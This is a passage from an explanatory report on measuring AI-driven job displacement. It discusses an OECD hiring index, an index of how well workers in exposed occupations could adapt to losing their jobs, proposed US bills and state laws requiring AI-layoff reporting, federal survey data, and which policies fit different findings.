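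A published ratio can also mislead because it rises when its denominator falls. A well-known index of AI hiring, published by the OECD, tracks the growth of AI-skilled hiring relative to all hiring. If a country hires 100 AI specialists in a year when it makes 10,000 hires, and 100 again when it makes only 8,000, their share rises by a quarter although firms have hired no more of them. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) tested whether the index could reveal displacement in 24 to 27 European countries. A higher index went with employment growth about half a point lower, but two or three countries produced most of that result, and in the data running to 2025 it disappeared when they excluded the 2021 break in the survey. The smallest effect their data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times the one they found. They want the publisher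 to release the underlying counts. That would remove the confusion caused by changes in total hiring, but something else could still have moved both hiring and employment.

### What displacement would cost

The same push does more damage to some workers than to others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of how well workers in each of 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the workforce, could cope with losing their jobs. It gives equal weight to four things:

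- savings that people can draw on quickly, after subtracting unsecured debt;
- how closely their skills match those that other jobs need, with more weight on large and growing occupations;
- how densely employed the places where they live are;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The result is a ranking from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

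Most workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are relatively well placed to adapt to losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for adaptive capacity, 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter, and 4.5 million fall in between, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Web designers and marketing managers score 100, interpreters and translators 29, and general secretaries 14. About 86% of the 6.1 million workers in the bottom quarter are women. The group's share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

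The index measures what losing a job would cost, and Manning and Aguirre say it does not predict who will lose one. A low score for secretaries is not evidence that AI is pushing them out, but it is a reason to look harder, because fewer job losses can do more total harm when each worker loses more. If 4,000 analysts lose their jobs and each ends up $5,000 worse off, the total loss is $20 million. If 2,000 secretaries lose theirs and each ends up $15,000 worse off, it is $30 million.

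Workers without savings often have to take the first job offered, so the share of leavers who go straight into work is least reliable for those harmed most by being pushed out.

The index scores occupations, not individuals, so a 56-year-old network architect who has spent an entire career at one small firm may be much worse placed than the occupation's top score implies. Research on education and job loss is also mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which graduates lost 20% of their pay after displacement and high school dropouts lost 3%, and another in which the better educated lost less. The index's largest weakness is that most of the underlying research covers layoffs in one firm or place at a time. A displaced analyst can usually become a different kind of analyst, but not if AI is cutting both kinds of job.

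### Proposals for better data

Congress was considering several bills but had passed none by early December 2026. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the best known, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in November 2025, and it went to the Senate's labour committee. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report their AI-related layoffs every quarter, along with hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*). The figures on unfilled positions would be the first official count of jobs that disappear without a layoff.

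A second bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, had a Senate hearing in July. It would have the Labor Department monitor how people move between jobs that AI affects, which bears more directly on whether workers are pushed out or drawn away, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

Some states have moved faster, but the results so far are discouraging. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. Giella reports that no employer had done so after a year, while companies nationwide blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Firms seem more willing to cite AI in public announcements than in government filings. California's SB 951, signed in September, will require employers to say when AI is behind a mass layoff, starting in July 2027. Connecticut's law took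 effect in October. New York's legislature has also passed a bill requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), and in late August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills, expresses doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. New York's experience supports that doubt. Even truthful reports would show only why employers acted, and would miss workers who resigned before a layoff or after a pay cut.

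Federal surveys are starting to ask workers about AI. In a Census Bureau survey, 55% said they had used it for at least one of eleven tasks at work (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to its time-use survey from January 2027, but as of July the questions still needed clearance from the White House budget office, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). Nine senators have also asked for AI questions in the household survey and a long-running survey of young people, and for JOLTS to include occupations and wages (letter in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact*, Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

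The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) supports the first two requests but opposes the third. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete JOLTS each month, and longer forms could discourage more of them from responding. The paper proposes adding occupation, hours and place of work to the quarterly wage records that almost all employers already send to their states. Some states have begun to do this, but most have not, and Congress has so far produced only a House draft recommending common standards.

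Adding an occupation to each earnings record is the most valuable proposal for telling push from pull. Researchers could then follow a claims clerk's pay from years before she left to years afterwards, see what job she entered and how exposed it was, and do the same for everyone else in the occupation. The records would still leave out freelancers. They would also miss short spells out of work, because someone who loses a job in February and finds another in April has earnings in both quarters. The records would not show why people left either. To find out, the government could expand the displaced-worker survey with the questions about earlier pay, other offers and whether the old terms were still available, and put them to people who quit as well. The Foundation's proposed questions are mostly about how people use AI in their current jobs, and none is about a job they left.

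The Labor Department has promised a hub to combine public and private data. In April an official said it would open in "the coming months" (FedScoop, *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026), but in August Beech still described it as a plan.

### Which policy suits which verdict

| Verdict | Policy that fits | Cost if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pushed | Unemployment benefits, retraining, wage insurance (which covers part of a pay cut) | Public money goes to people who were moving to better jobs anyway |
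| Mostly pulled | More training places and easier licensing at the destination; help for old employers to recruit | People with shrinking incomes get no help, and their losses can last a decade |
| Mostly missing entrants | Apprenticeships and subsidised first jobs | Young people train for an occupation that they would have been right to avoid |
| Mostly stuck in worsening jobs | Grants or loans for training and moving | People leave jobs that would have recovered |
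| Mostly leaving early out of fear | Better public forecasts | Officials reassure people who were right to go |

GovAI warns that overreacting could misallocate resources and that preparing too little could leave workers unsupported. For an individual worker, preparing too little is the worse mistake. An auditor who receives a retraining grant she didn't need loses nothing, while a claims clerk who needed one and didn't get it may earn less for years.

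If the indicators show that workers are being pushed out, a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 would be a suitable response. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of worker and let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. That trigger suits a general slump better than job losses in a few occupations. If all 6.1 million highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity lost their jobs and nobody else did, the national rate would rise from 4.0% to about 7.6%, still below 8.5%.

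A range for the share of leavers who were pushed can be enough to choose a policy. Suppose support costs $8,000 a person, saves a pushed worker $20,000 in lost pay and does nothing for anyone else. Offering it to all 10,000 leavers from an occupation costs $80 million and pays for itself if more than 40% of them were pushed. For the claims clerks, the benefit is at least $170 million. For the auditors, it is at most $60 million, so a general offer would waste money. For the technical writers, it is between $76 million and $140 million. The offer would lose at most $4 million, so the government need not wait for a better estimate.

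Some policies don't require knowing whether workers in an occupation were mostly pushed out or drawn away, because people qualify based on their own circumstances. Unemployment insurance pays people who are out of work, so it excludes an auditor who left for a better job. But it also excludes technical writers who went straight into worse-paid jobs, as those with few savings are most likely to do. Wage insurance would cover them if it compared their new pay with what they earned before the old job got worse.
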